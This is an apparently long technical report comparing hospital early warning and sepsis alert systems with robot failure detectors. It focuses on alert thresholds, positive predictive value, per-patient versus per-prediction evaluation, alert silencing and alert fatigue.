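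The Royal College of Physicians chose the thresholds partly with staffing in mind. It wanted to avoid overwhelming the response teams, but it also didn't want a score so insensitive that the teams never responded. In its development data, about 5% of patients in a typical acute medical admissions area would score 5 or more, and it took this as support for calling a response team at that score.

Pankhurst and colleagues estimated how many staff a hospital would need to follow these rules. They assumed that each response takes one hour of a clinician's time and that a full-time clinician works 1,760 hours a year. The first two columns of figures below use each patient's first score of the day.

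| Alert rule | Deaths and intensive care admissions caught | Alerts per event caught | Clinicians per 100 beds, one response per patient per day | Clinicians per 100 beds, every alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 55% | 84 | 4.6 | 13.6 |
| 5 or more, or a single 3 | 50% | 76 | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| 5 or more | 46% | 52 | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| 7 or more | 26% | 25 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

At a threshold of 5, answering every alert would take nearly eight full-time clinicians per 100 beds. Raising the threshold to 7 would cut this by about two-thirds, but the share of events caught would fall from 46% to 26%. Near the current thresholds, lowering the threshold enough to catch another 10% of events roughly doubles the number of alerts. A threshold of 2 would catch 78% of events, but 39% of patients would trigger an alert with their first score of the day.

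### The single-measurement trigger

The original 2012 NEWS treated 3 points for any one measurement as equivalent to a total of 5, because its designers worried that staff might ignore a very abnormal reading if the total stayed low. *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), the Royal College of Physicians' current points table, assigns 3 points to a systolic blood pressure of 90. A patient with that reading and no other abnormality could be bleeding internally or have naturally low blood pressure.

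The Royal College of Physicians downgraded this trigger in 2017, after an analysis of a large patient dataset found that it would add 40% to the workload and only 3% to the detection of bad outcomes. The Birmingham figures are very similar. Adding the single-3 rule to a threshold of 5 raised the number of alerts by 41% across all scores and raised sensitivity by 3.5 percentage points on first daily scores.

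Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 would have caught more events than the single-3 rule, with fewer extra alerts for each. On first daily scores, the single-3 rule added 8,040 alerts and caught 20 more events, or about 400 alerts per extra event. Lowering the threshold added 12,691 alerts and caught 50 more events, or about 250 alerts per extra event. The exact ratios are uncertain because the numbers of extra events are small, but these data don't support giving a single extreme reading the same response as a total of 5.

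Nurses seem to take single extreme readings seriously. In *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues (2024) studied respiratory patients in Nottingham, England, during evenings, nights and weekends. When the total score was 4, staff arranged an urgent medical review after 4.7% of observations that included a measurement scoring 3 and 0.7% of those that didn't. This shows what worried staff, but not whether those patients did worse. The protocol at Norfolk and Norwich University Hospitals still calls for a rapid medical assessment when any one measurement scores 3.

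### Criticism of the threshold of 5

Pankhurst and colleagues concluded that responding to alerts at the current thresholds would take enough staff time to compete with other ways of getting patients assessed, and that the response rules should be reviewed. Their study covers one hospital, and the figures would differ at hospitals with sicker or healthier patients. The Birmingham staff were already responding to alerts from an older score. If those responses prevented some deaths or intensive care admissions, NEWS2 would look less accurate than it was.

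One answer to the criticism is that a high score matters most when it is new. The Royal College of Physicians' *Additional guidance* ties escalation to a score of 5 or 6 that is new for the patient, and it allows other thresholds. Without such a rule, someone with chronic lung disease who normally scores 5 could trigger an urgent review at every set of observations.

Staff can also filter the alerts. In Nottingham, 8,971 of 35,991 sets of observations (25%) scored 5 or more, but only 586 of these led to an urgent medical review. Experienced nurses could see every patient's score and decided which patients the on-call doctors should visit. They also sent doctors to patients with lower scores, who accounted for 101 of the 687 reviews. Gonem and colleagues included only patients with at least one recorded task related to deterioration, so a typical ward would probably have fewer high scores.

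A PPV of 2% may also understate how useful the alerts are, because an alert counts as correct only if the patient dies or goes to intensive care within a day. If the patient improves after a bag of fluid, the alert counts as false. In Nottingham, 58% of the urgent reviews led to a change in treatment. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 2%, because nurses had already selected the patients, but it suggests that many "false" alerts can be useful.

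Reviews at a score of exactly 5 were the least likely to change treatment, at 38%. Gonem and colleagues suggest that staff may have requested some of these reviews because the protocol required them. If so, a strict threshold creates extra work at the cut-off, where neither the score nor the nurse's concern is very high. The study doesn't establish whether nurses were right to ignore so many high scores, because patients who were never reviewed might have benefited from a review.

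### Comparing scores at the same threshold

A hospital also has to choose which score to use, however well it sets the threshold. Edelson and colleagues compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays between 2019 and 2023. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient died on a ward or moved directly from a ward to intensive care. Three were points tables: NEWS, NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The other three were commercial models: eCARTv5, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts deterioration in general and is separate from Epic's sepsis models.

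Scores on different scales can't be compared directly, so the researchers matched the thresholds. For the moderate-risk threshold, they picked the value on each scale whose sensitivity was closest to that of a NEWS of 5. For the high-risk threshold, they matched the specificity of a NEWS of 7.

| Score | AUROC | PPV at moderate threshold | PPV at high threshold | Sensitivity at high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
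| eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 42.5% |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 30.5% |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 31.5% |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 27.9% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 24.2% |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 27.6% |

The machine-learning model eCARTv5 was clearly the best, but the free points table beat both of the other commercial models. NEWS and the Rothman Index have almost the same AUROC, yet at the moderate threshold NEWS had a PPV of 9.5% and the Rothman Index 6.9%. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, and a hospital uses only one or two of them. (The moderate-threshold PPV for MEWS looks better than it should, because no value on its short scale matched the sensitivity of the others. The nearest one caught only 43.7% of cases.)

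At the moderate threshold, eCARTv5 flagged 73,761 hospital stays and caught 13,989 deteriorations, while NEWS flagged 115,301 and caught 14,055. NEWS therefore found 66 more cases but raised about 41,500 more false alerts. On these counts alone, NEWS would be the better choice only if a missed case were more than 600 times as bad as a false alert, though it also had a longer median lead time, at 31 hours against 22.

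At the high threshold, the median lead time was 11 hours for eCARTv5, 8 for NEWS, 1 for the Epic index and 0 for the Rothman Index. The researchers gave every missed case a lead time of zero, so these medians depend on how many deteriorations each score caught as well as how early it caught them. The Rothman Index caught fewer than half of the deteriorations at this threshold, so its median had to be zero, however early its successful alerts came.

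The researchers had a stake in the result. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* discloses that Edelson has equity in AgileMD, the company behind eCART, and that both Edelson and Churpek have patents on the score. The study calculated eCARTv5 and the points tables afterwards from stored records, whereas the Epic and Rothman scores had run live, where staff could see and act on them. The ranking was consistent between campuses with and without mobile alerts, which is somewhat reassuring. But the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS in two of three earlier studies that Edelson and colleagues cite, which they attribute partly to different definitions of deterioration.

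A later paper, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025), also found that eCARTv5 outperformed NEWS, with an AUROC of 0.834 against 0.766. The score's developers ran this test, so it isn't independent confirmation. An earlier version, eCARTv2, reached 0.775, barely above NEWS. Machine learning can therefore improve on a points table, but a hospital can't assume that any particular model does.

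For robots, the equivalent of NEWS would be a simple rule like the fixed one in the study by Jiang and colleagues, which sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds. It seems sensible to compare any learned failure detector with such a rule at the same sensitivity. This is an inference from the hospital results, but the comparison takes little effort.

### Thresholds from successful robot attempts

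Pankhurst and colleagues could judge each NEWS2 threshold against 580 deaths and intensive care admissions. Robot developers often have few recorded failures, and causing more on purpose could damage the robot or its surroundings. Some therefore build failure detectors from successful attempts alone. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors that need no failure data. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a detector that also needs none.

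Conformal prediction can set a threshold from such data. The team records successful rollouts, calculates the detector's score at every step, and keeps the highest score from each rollout. It then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of these highest scores exceeds it. The team uses the highest score because the detector checks the robot many times during a rollout, and a single score above the threshold triggers an alert. A detector with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 50 independent steps would interrupt about 39% of successful rollouts.

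Suppose a laboratory has 19 successful rollouts and will accept false alarms on 10% of successes. It takes the highest score from each rollout, sorts these scores from low to high, and uses the 18th as the threshold. If the next successful rollout happens under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 possible places in this order. Two of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%. This holds for any kind of score, even if the detector is poor at recognizing failures.

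The same reasoning shows how much data the method needs. With $M$ calibration rollouts, the next success has a 1 in $M+1$ chance of scoring higher than all of them, so a laboratory needs at least 99 rollouts to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 1%. Römer and colleagues used 50 rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for each task on a real robot. With 10 rollouts, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is about 9%.

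Conformal prediction limits the share of successes that trigger an alert, which is 1 − specificity. As Römer and colleagues point out, it doesn't limit missed failures. It also doesn't determine PPV, which depends on sensitivity and the base rate as well. Scores from a random-number generator would also meet the 10% limit with a conformal threshold, but the alerts would contain the same proportion of failures as the whole set of rollouts.

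### Requiring both signals or accepting either

FIPER calculates two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. A small neural network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on images from successful rollouts, and it copies them badly on images unlike those. The second score measures how uncertain the robot's control model is. The detector samples many possible next movements from the model and measures how scattered they are. It uses entropy instead of a simple spread because a competent robot may be equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Its sampled movements then form two tight groups, whereas those from an uncertain model are scattered widely.

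FIPER adds up each score over a short window, so a single odd moment has less effect. By default, it sends an alert only when both scores are above their thresholds. Römer and colleagues also tried sending an alert if either score was above its threshold, which resembles the single-3 rule in NEWS. They tested both rules on five tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. To provoke failures, they changed, for example, the size of the blocks or the starting position of the rope.

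The table shows average results for two kinds of threshold. The constant threshold is the conformal one described above. The time-varying threshold has a separate value for each moment of the task, based on the successful rollouts' scores at that moment, and has no guarantee for the rollout as a whole. The last column applies the PPV formula to these averages, assuming the robot fails in 2% of its attempts.

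| Alert when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged | PPV if 2% of attempts fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both scores are high | constant | 59% | 13% | 8% |
| both scores are high | time-varying | 91% | 35% | 5% |
| either score is high | constant | 93% | 57% | 3% |
| either score is high | time-varying | 100% | 95% | 2% |

Römer and colleagues prefer to require both signals and use the time-varying threshold, the combination that did best on their main measure. That measure rewards early detection and gives failures as a group the same weight as successes as a group. This is reasonable for comparing detectors, but a fleet operator with a 2% failure rate has 49 successes for every failure, and flagging 35% of those successes would be a serious burden.

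They suggest accepting either signal, rather than requiring both, when a failure could injure someone or break expensive equipment. In 1,000 attempts with 20 failures, switching from "both" to "either" at the constant threshold would catch about 7 more failures and add about 430 false alerts. By net benefit, the switch is worthwhile only if a missed failure is more than about 60 times as bad as a false alert. A crushed hand is certainly that bad, though spilled water probably isn't. Alerts also came earlier with "either", on average 20% of the way through the maximum task time instead of 45%.

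The constant threshold flagged 13% of successes even when both scores had to be high. The researchers had set limits between 1% and 10%, so the guarantee did not hold in these tests. This is probably mainly because the tests included successes under changed conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The researchers also trained and calibrated the detector on the same rollouts, which technically breaks one of the guarantee's assumptions. Real fleets will meet changed conditions too, so a team should measure its false alarm rate in use and treat the conformal figure as a starting point.

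### Forty robots and one operator

In a hypothetical fleet, 40 robots each attempt 12 tasks an hour. The failure detector catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successes, which is better than any of the FIPER results above. An operator spends two minutes on each alert.

| Per hour | 2% of attempts fail | 0.5% of attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 480 | 480 |
| Failures | 9.6 | 2.4 |
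| True alerts | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| False alerts | 23.5 | 23.9 |
| PPV | 27% | 8% |
| Operator's time | 64 minutes | 52 minutes |

At a 2% failure rate, each hour's alerts take one operator more than an hour to handle. If the failure rate falls to 0.5%, the operator saves only 12 minutes an hour, because nearly all of the work comes from false alerts. Even a fleet that never failed would need 48 minutes of attention an hour. At the lower failure rate, about one alert in 12 is a real problem, down from more than one in four.

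With the "both scores, constant threshold" version of FIPER, the same fleet at a 2% failure rate would produce about 67 alerts an hour and need more than two operators.

The team could raise the threshold as the robots improve. To get the PPV back to 27% at a failure rate of 0.5%, it would have to cut false alarms from 5% to about 1.2% of successes. Conformal calibration at that level needs at least 80 successful rollouts, which this fleet produces in about ten minutes. But a higher threshold would also miss more failures, and the team can measure how many only with recorded failures.

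Making false alerts quicker to dismiss may help just as much. If a short video clip let the operator reject a false alert in 30 seconds, the original workload would drop from 64 minutes to about 29 without any change to the detector.

### Fixed thresholds and ranked lists

An operator could work down a list of robots in order of risk instead of answering every alert above a fixed threshold. This would keep the operator's workload steady, which a fixed threshold does not, but the level of risk at which a robot gets attention would vary.

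In the invented fleet, the operator has time for 30 checks an hour. When 0.5% of attempts fail, the threshold produces 26 alerts an hour, so an operator who always did 30 checks would spend four of them on robots below the threshold. If a batch of unfamiliar objects pushes the failure rate to 10%, the threshold produces about 65 alerts an hour, 43 of them real, and checking them all would take 130 minutes. An operator who answered them in order of arrival would reach 30, about 20 of them real. An operator who started with the highest scores should find more than 20 real ones, as long as the score still ranks the robots above the threshold well.

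Combining the two methods looks better than using either alone. The threshold determines whether a robot needs attention, and the ranking determines which robot gets it first when the operator is busy. The Nottingham hospital did roughly this, except that experienced nurses did the ranking, using what they knew about the patients as well as the score. No published study seems to compare the two methods on a robot fleet, so the case for combining them rests on this hospital's practice and the arithmetic above.

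Ranking also requires scores that mean the same thing for every robot. Every patient's NEWS2 total comes from the same table, but a detector's raw score may run higher for folding rope than for pushing a chair, even when both robots are doing well. A team could replace each raw score with its percentile among scores from successful attempts at the same task. This would measure how unusual each robot's score is for its task, but not how likely the robot is to fail. If one task fails in 10% of attempts and another in 0.5%, two equally unusual robots have very different chances of failing. The robot on the task that fails more often should be listed first, unless a failure on the other task would do much more harm.

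## Accuracy per patient and accuracy per alert

Many of the sepsis figures so far count each hospital stay once, although Epic's models rescore every patient every 15 minutes. When each stay is counted once, a PPV of 15% means that 15% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The share of alerts followed by sepsis can be much lower.

### Two ways of counting

Researchers measure accuracy per patient by reducing each stay to one number, usually the highest score before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, before they left. If that number reaches the threshold, the stay counts as flagged. They measure accuracy per prediction by judging every score separately. A score that reaches the threshold is correct only if sepsis begins within a set time afterward, such as eight hours, called the horizon.

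Suppose a hospital checks two patients' scores once an hour. Patient A develops sepsis 40 hours after arriving. Her score is above the threshold at five checks on the first day and at three more shortly before hour 40. Patient B's score is above the threshold at four checks, and he goes home after 30 hours without sepsis. Per patient, the PPV is 50%, because one of the two flagged patients developed sepsis. Per prediction, it is 25%, because only 3 of the 12 high scores were followed by sepsis within eight hours. Patient A's five early scores count as false alerts in the second calculation but not in the first.

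The PPV also depends heavily on the horizon. If the horizon covered the rest of the stay, all eight of patient A's high scores would be correct and the PPV would be 67%. Wong and colleagues saw the same effect in real data, where the PPV per prediction was 2% to 4% with a four-hour horizon and 13% to 26% with one that covered the rest of the stay.

The measure a hospital needs depends on what staff do with an alert. If an alert puts the patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, accuracy per patient is a reasonable measure. If it sends a nurse to the bedside now, the nurse needs to know how likely sepsis is in the next few hours. For this reason, *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, by Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, argues for judging every prediction. It warns that choosing a model on its accuracy per patient can contribute to alarm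 fatigue.

### The Tufts study

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured accuracy per patient and per alert for the same patients. They studied 31,951 hospitalizations at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston, over 11 weeks in 2024. Patients developed sepsis in 1,049 of them (3.3%). Staff couldn't see the scores from version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, so the scores didn't affect care. A score of 25 or more, the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation, counted as an alert.

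| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | one hospitalization | one patient at one hour of the stay |
| Score used | highest in the 8 hours before sepsis, or in the whole stay if there was none | highest in the past 2 hours |
| Correct alert | the patient develops sepsis | sepsis begins within the next 8 hours |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | about 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

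Many hospitals would switch the alerts on at an AUROC of 0.86 but probably not at 0.62. Per patient, the model also had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 88%.

The figure of 24 false alerts for each correct one counts hourly checks, not messages sent to staff. A patient whose score stays above 25 for six hours without developing sepsis adds at least six false alerts. Even a brief spike counts at two consecutive checks, because each check uses the highest score from the past two hours. A real system might send a single message in either case.

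### Why the two results differ

Tuttle and colleagues' main explanation is that the calculation per patient uses the outcome to choose which scores to count. It includes the whole stay for a patient without sepsis, but only the eight hours before onset for a patient with sepsis. Nobody at the bedside could have identified those eight hours at the time, and any earlier false alerts are left out. They accept that sensitivity and specificity are each meaningful here, but argue that the AUROC built from them doesn't match any decision a clinician faces.

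They also point to length of stay. The median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for patients with it. A patient who leaves after three hours has been scored only about a dozen times, so there are few chances for a false alert.

Length of stay can also lower the AUROC per patient. Do and colleagues tested a different sepsis model on 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin, where patients without sepsis tended to have longer records than those with sepsis had before onset. The extra scores gave these patients higher maximums, as probably happened in Kamran and colleagues' test, and made them look riskier than they were. The AUROC per prediction was 0.67, and the AUROC per patient was about the same. The researchers then paired each patient without sepsis with one who had it, and cut the first patient's record at the hour when the second developed sepsis. This raised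 the AUROC per patient by 0.08. To interpret an AUROC per patient, a reader therefore needs to know which group had longer records.

Part of the fall in PPV at Tufts comes from a lower base rate. Sepsis in the next eight hours is rarer than sepsis at some point in a stay, so even a good model will have a lower PPV per prediction than per patient.

### Silencing

Since a score can stay high for hours, many hospitals silence further alerts about a patient for a set time after the first, which greatly reduces the number of alerts. At a threshold that caught 80% of the scores preceding sepsis, Do and colleagues' model produced 0.55 alerts an hour for each Berlin patient without sepsis. Silencing for four hours reduced that to 0.14. For twelve such patients, that means fewer than two false alerts an hour instead of nearly seven. Alerts about patients who did develop sepsis fell by about the same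 proportion, from 0.74 to 0.18 an hour, so the remaining alerts were no more accurate. Wong and colleagues likewise found that eight hours of silencing left the PPV low.

At Tufts, when Tuttle and colleagues muted further alerts for eight hours after each alert, the model's AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think this happened because patients who eventually develop sepsis often have an early false alert, which mutes a later, correct one.

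Here is how that could happen, with invented times:

1. At 10:00 a patient's score briefly reaches 27. Staff get an alert, find nothing wrong and move on. The system mutes further alerts about this patient until 18:00.
2. At 15:00 the score rises above 25 again, this time because of a worsening infection. Nobody gets a message.
3. At 18:00 the silence ends. The score is still high, so staff get a second alert.
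4. At 18:30 the patient meets the criteria for sepsis.

The 10:00 alert counts as false because sepsis began eight and a half hours later. Silencing the 15:00 alert cut the staff's warning from three and a half hours to 30 minutes. If the score had dipped below 25 just before 18:00, staff might have had no second alert.

The timing of the Tufts alerts makes this plausible. In the first two hours after admission, 13.6% of predictions reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. An alert in those two hours would mute further alerts for that patient until between hours 8 and 10, and 72% of the sepsis cases began within the first 12 hours.

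Even so, the AUROC of 0.53 may overstate the harm. The silence and the horizon both last eight hours, so if sepsis begins during the silence, the alert that started the silence was correct and staff had already been warned. If the muted hours count as hours without an alert, the calculation still counts them as missed cases. Muting also removes mostly high scores, and an AUROC calculated without them is a poor measure of the alerts staff receive. A more informative test would compare how many sepsis patients get at least one timely alert with and without silencing, and how much later that alert comes with silencing. A hospital could also allow a new alert during the silence if the score rises much further.

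### Higher figures at other hospitals

Other tests of version 2 found better accuracy per prediction. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 across four health systems, using horizons of 4 and 12 hours. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 at Mass General Brigham under conditions similar to those at Tufts: both are in the Boston area, and both ran the model silently with an eight-hour horizon.

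Local training is an obvious explanation, because all of those hospitals had trained the model on their own past patients, while Tufts used Epic's general version. Tuttle and colleagues expect that training on Tufts data would have improved their results.

The Tufts study's averaging method may also matter. The study calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission, comparing only patients at the same point in their stay, and then averaged across the hours. The other two studies seem to have pooled scores from all hours. Pooling rewards a model for giving higher scores early in a stay, when most sepsis begins. A score that started at the same value for every patient and fell by one point every hour would look useful in a pooled comparison but would get exactly 0.5 under the Tufts method.

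The Tufts average also weights each hour according to how many patients were still in hospital. A 30-hour stay counts at nearly 30 hourly checks and a four-hour stay at two or three, so much of the weight probably falls on later hours, when there were few sepsis cases to detect. The two methods measure different things, and neither is wrong, but nobody has separated the effect of the averaging from the effect of local training.

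Age has a similar effect on accuracy per patient. The AUROC was 0.86 overall but only 0.75 among patients over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. Some of the overall accuracy probably comes from easy comparisons between frail older patients and healthy younger ones. The model flagged about a third of the patients over 69 who never developed sepsis.

The Tufts study is a preprint from one health system, so its AUROC of 0.62 needs confirmation. It also excluded 119 hospitalizations in which the first score came only when sepsis began. If these counted as missed cases, sensitivity per patient would fall from 62% to 56%. The low PPV is better supported. Wong and colleagues found PPVs of 2% to 5% per prediction at horizons of 4 and 12 hours, even with locally trained models and higher AUROCs, so the Tufts figure of 4% looks typical.

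### Scoring robot detectors by rollout

Robot researchers often count per rollout, which is equivalent to counting per patient. In the FIPER results in the previous section, for example, a successful rollout counts as one false alarm if the detector triggers at any point.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, also count per rollout but pay more attention to when the alarm comes. Their detector learns from successful attempts how the camera image should change after each commanded movement, and its score rises when the image changes differently. They tested it on four tasks, including picking up a needle in simulation and pulling back artificial tissue with a real surgical robot. People marked the moment each failure began, and the researchers counted a failed rollout as detected only if the score was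 above the threshold at or after that moment. Using the robot's wrist camera, the detector caught 306 of 320 failures (95.6%) and flagged 2 of 80 successes (2.5%).

Huang and colleagues report alarms before the onset of failure separately and don't count them as detections. This is sensible because such an alarm might be a useful early warning or a false alarm in a rollout that went wrong later for an unrelated reason. Sepsis researchers face the same ambiguity, but they usually give credit only for alerts before onset, since their models are supposed to predict sepsis rather than detect it.

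Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) treat early alarms as a bad sign in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. Their detector reads signals inside the neural network that controls the robot. With one control model in simulation, 7% to 21% of its alarms came before the failure began. For a simpler monitor that read the network's raw activity, the share was 29% to 38% on two of the three sets of tasks. They take the lower share as evidence that their detector responds to the failure rather than to differences between attempts that were present from the start. That is plausible, but if the detector could predict failures, some of those early alarms would be its most useful.

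The problem with length of stay exists for robots too. In another of Ahmed and colleagues' simulated tests, failed attempts always ran until the time limit, so a monitor could have detected failures from their length alone. They therefore scored only the opening part of each attempt, where length alone gave an AUROC of 0.50. Any study that compares the highest scores from long failed attempts and short successful ones needs a similar precaution.

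Silencing alerts could also cause operators to miss failures, though this is an inference from the hospital results. Suppose an operator dismisses a false alert 20 seconds into a 200-second task, and the software mutes that robot until the task ends. If the robot drops a beaker at 150 seconds, the operator gets no alert. A study that counts any alarm in a failed rollout as a detection would still record this failure as detected, because of the false alert at 20 seconds.

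### False alerts per robot-hour

A false-alarm rate per rollout doesn't show how often the detector will interrupt an operator, because rollouts vary so much in length. Suppose a robot works without breaks, each task takes $T$ seconds, nearly all attempts succeed, and the detector sends one alert in a share $f$ of the successful ones. Then

$$\text{false alerts per robot-hour} \approx \frac{3600}{T} \times f.$$

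With $f$ = 5%, a robot doing 30-second tasks makes 120 attempts an hour and produces 6 false alerts, while one doing 10-minute tasks makes 6 attempts and produces 0.3. The last column below shows the highest $f$ at which one operator with 20 robots would get no more than 10 false alerts an hour.

| Length of task | False alerts per robot-hour at 5% | For 20 robots | $f$ needed for 10 an hour from 20 robots |
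|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 6 | 120 | 0.4% |
| 2 minutes | 1.5 | 30 | 1.7% |
| 10 minutes | 0.3 | 6 | 8.3% |

A detector that looks excellent in a paper could therefore be unusable on short tasks, while a mediocre one could be acceptable on long tasks. Pauses between tasks would lower these numbers, and repeated alerts within a rollout would raise them. The robot figure corresponds directly to the alerts per patient-hour that Do and colleagues report.

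*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) provides a realistic example. Its detector measures how much two slightly different copies of the robot's control model differ in their next action. The detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left unflagged, was 72%, the highest of the methods compared. It left 81% of successes unflagged, in tests that included unfamiliar scenes. If tasks took 30 seconds, flagging the other 19% would mean about 23 false alerts per robot-hour.

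Small tests also leave the hourly figure very uncertain. Huang and colleagues' 2 false alarms in 80 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 0.7% to 8.7% (95% interval). For 30-second tasks, that is roughly 1 to 10 false alerts per robot-hour. Running the detector silently on working robots for a few days, as Tufts did with Epic's model, would give a much better estimate, and the team would only have to count alerts and check whether each one was justified.

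### Failures flagged early enough to act

An operator also needs to know what share of all failures the detector flags early enough to act on. Lead times don't provide this, because they cover only the failures the detector caught.

In the Tufts results, the model flagged 650 of the 1,049 sepsis cases before onset, with a median lead time of 2 hours. A quarter of those alerts came 45 minutes or less before onset.

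| Warning needed before onset | Share of all sepsis cases flagged in time |
|---|---|
| any | 62% |
| 45 minutes | about 46% |
| 2 hours | about 31% |

Huang and colleagues' robot failure detector raised an alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The average delay was 0.07 seconds when simulated blood covered the camera, but 3.44 seconds when a needle started in an unfamiliar position. A surgeon whose hands are already on the controls might be able to use a warning that arrives after one second, but a remote operator who first has to open the robot's camera view would probably learn of the failure too late to prevent it.

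Ahmed and colleagues compared their detector with a human operator on a real robot that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. Their best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures, with a median of two seconds between its alarm and the operator stopping the arm. This is encouraging but comes from very few attempts. The operator was there to stop a failing attempt within about two seconds. Someone responsible for twenty robots would often be looking elsewhere, so the detector might save that person far more than two seconds.

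A single number that combines accuracy and timing, like the main measure in the FIPER tests, doesn't show how long an operator will have to respond. The detector from Römer, Seeliger and their co-authors averaged 0.60 on such a measure, but with that score an operator could have two seconds or twenty.

To calculate the share of failures flagged in time, a team would have to record when each alert came, how long the operator took to gain control, and when it became too late to help. The time when the failure began is often a poor substitute for the time when it became too late. A gripper that closes beside a bowl has failed, but it can usually open and try again. When a beaker starts to slip, the operator may have less than a second to act.

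## How staff respond to alerts, and what outcome trials found

An alert that comes early enough still has to reach someone who opens it, checks the patient and starts treatment. Hospitals make very different choices about which staff get the alert, whether it interrupts them, what they must do with it and whom they can call. These differences may be one reason trials of sepsis alerts have had mixed results.

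### Two routes from alert to bedside

*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) studied a machine-learning sepsis model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), at five Johns Hopkins hospitals in the Maryland and Washington area. When a patient's score crosses the threshold, an icon appears in the clinician's patient list. TREWS sends no pop-up or pager message, and the clinician can carry on working without responding.

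Clicking the icon opens a page with the factors that led to the alert, the estimated risks of sepsis and death, and the status of any sepsis treatment. The clinician can then record whether the patient has sepsis at that moment, but doesn't have to. A nurse can also look first and pass the alert on if the patient has signs of a new or worsening infection, or seems confused. The model doesn't use antibiotics as an input, which avoids one of the leaks in Epic's original model.

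Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California keep the alerts away from ward staff altogether. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describe the system, the Advance Alert Monitor. Every hour, a logistic regression estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care. If the risk over the next 12 hours is 8% or more, this happens:

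1. A specially trained nurse, working remotely, gets the alert and reviews the patient's chart.
2. The remote nurse contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient in a set way and calls the patient's doctor.
3. The doctor can start a rescue plan, which may include a move to intensive care, or arrange an urgent palliative care consultation.
4. The remote nurse follows the patient afterwards and checks that staff are keeping to the program's standards.

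The rapid response nurses are on duty day and night and have no regular patients, so an alert doesn't pull them away from other patients. The system also sends few alerts. At this threshold it catches 49% of deteriorations and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients (2.8 per 100 by Pankhurst and colleagues' count). In Birmingham, a NEWS2 threshold of 5 caught a similar share of events but flagged about 5 in 100 patients on their first score of the day alone. The comparison is rough because the hospitals and the events differ.

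### What alert fatigue means

Clinicians override an alert when they close it without doing what it recommends. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review which found that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of medication alerts. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, a term people use for two different things. One is overload, in which staff get so many alerts, many of them useless, that they can't pick out the ones that matter. The other is desensitisation, in which staff respond to an alert when it is new but gradually stop noticing it.

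A hospital whose staff are overloaded with alerts should send fewer useless ones, while a hospital whose staff have become desensitised could retire old alerts or change how they look. Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Between 2010 and mid-2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and screening tests, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

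The results mostly support the overload explanation. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. If clinicians who get three reminders a visit accept 20% of them, this pattern suggests that those who get five would accept about 10%. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning that the clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats.

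Clinicians with more patients or more visits accepted about as many alerts as their colleagues, so being busy did not seem to matter. There was also no clear sign of desensitisation. Of the six new reminders that the researchers could follow over time, only one showed responses peaking early and then declining. It was for flu vaccines, which patients often get elsewhere as the season goes on. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

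This was an observational comparison between clinicians, so those who got more reminders may have differed in other ways. Vaccine reminders are also very different from sepsis alerts. But Henry and colleagues found a similar pattern with TREWS. Clinicians were less likely to respond promptly if their unit had had many alerts in the previous 24 hours, while a high number of new admissions made no significant difference.

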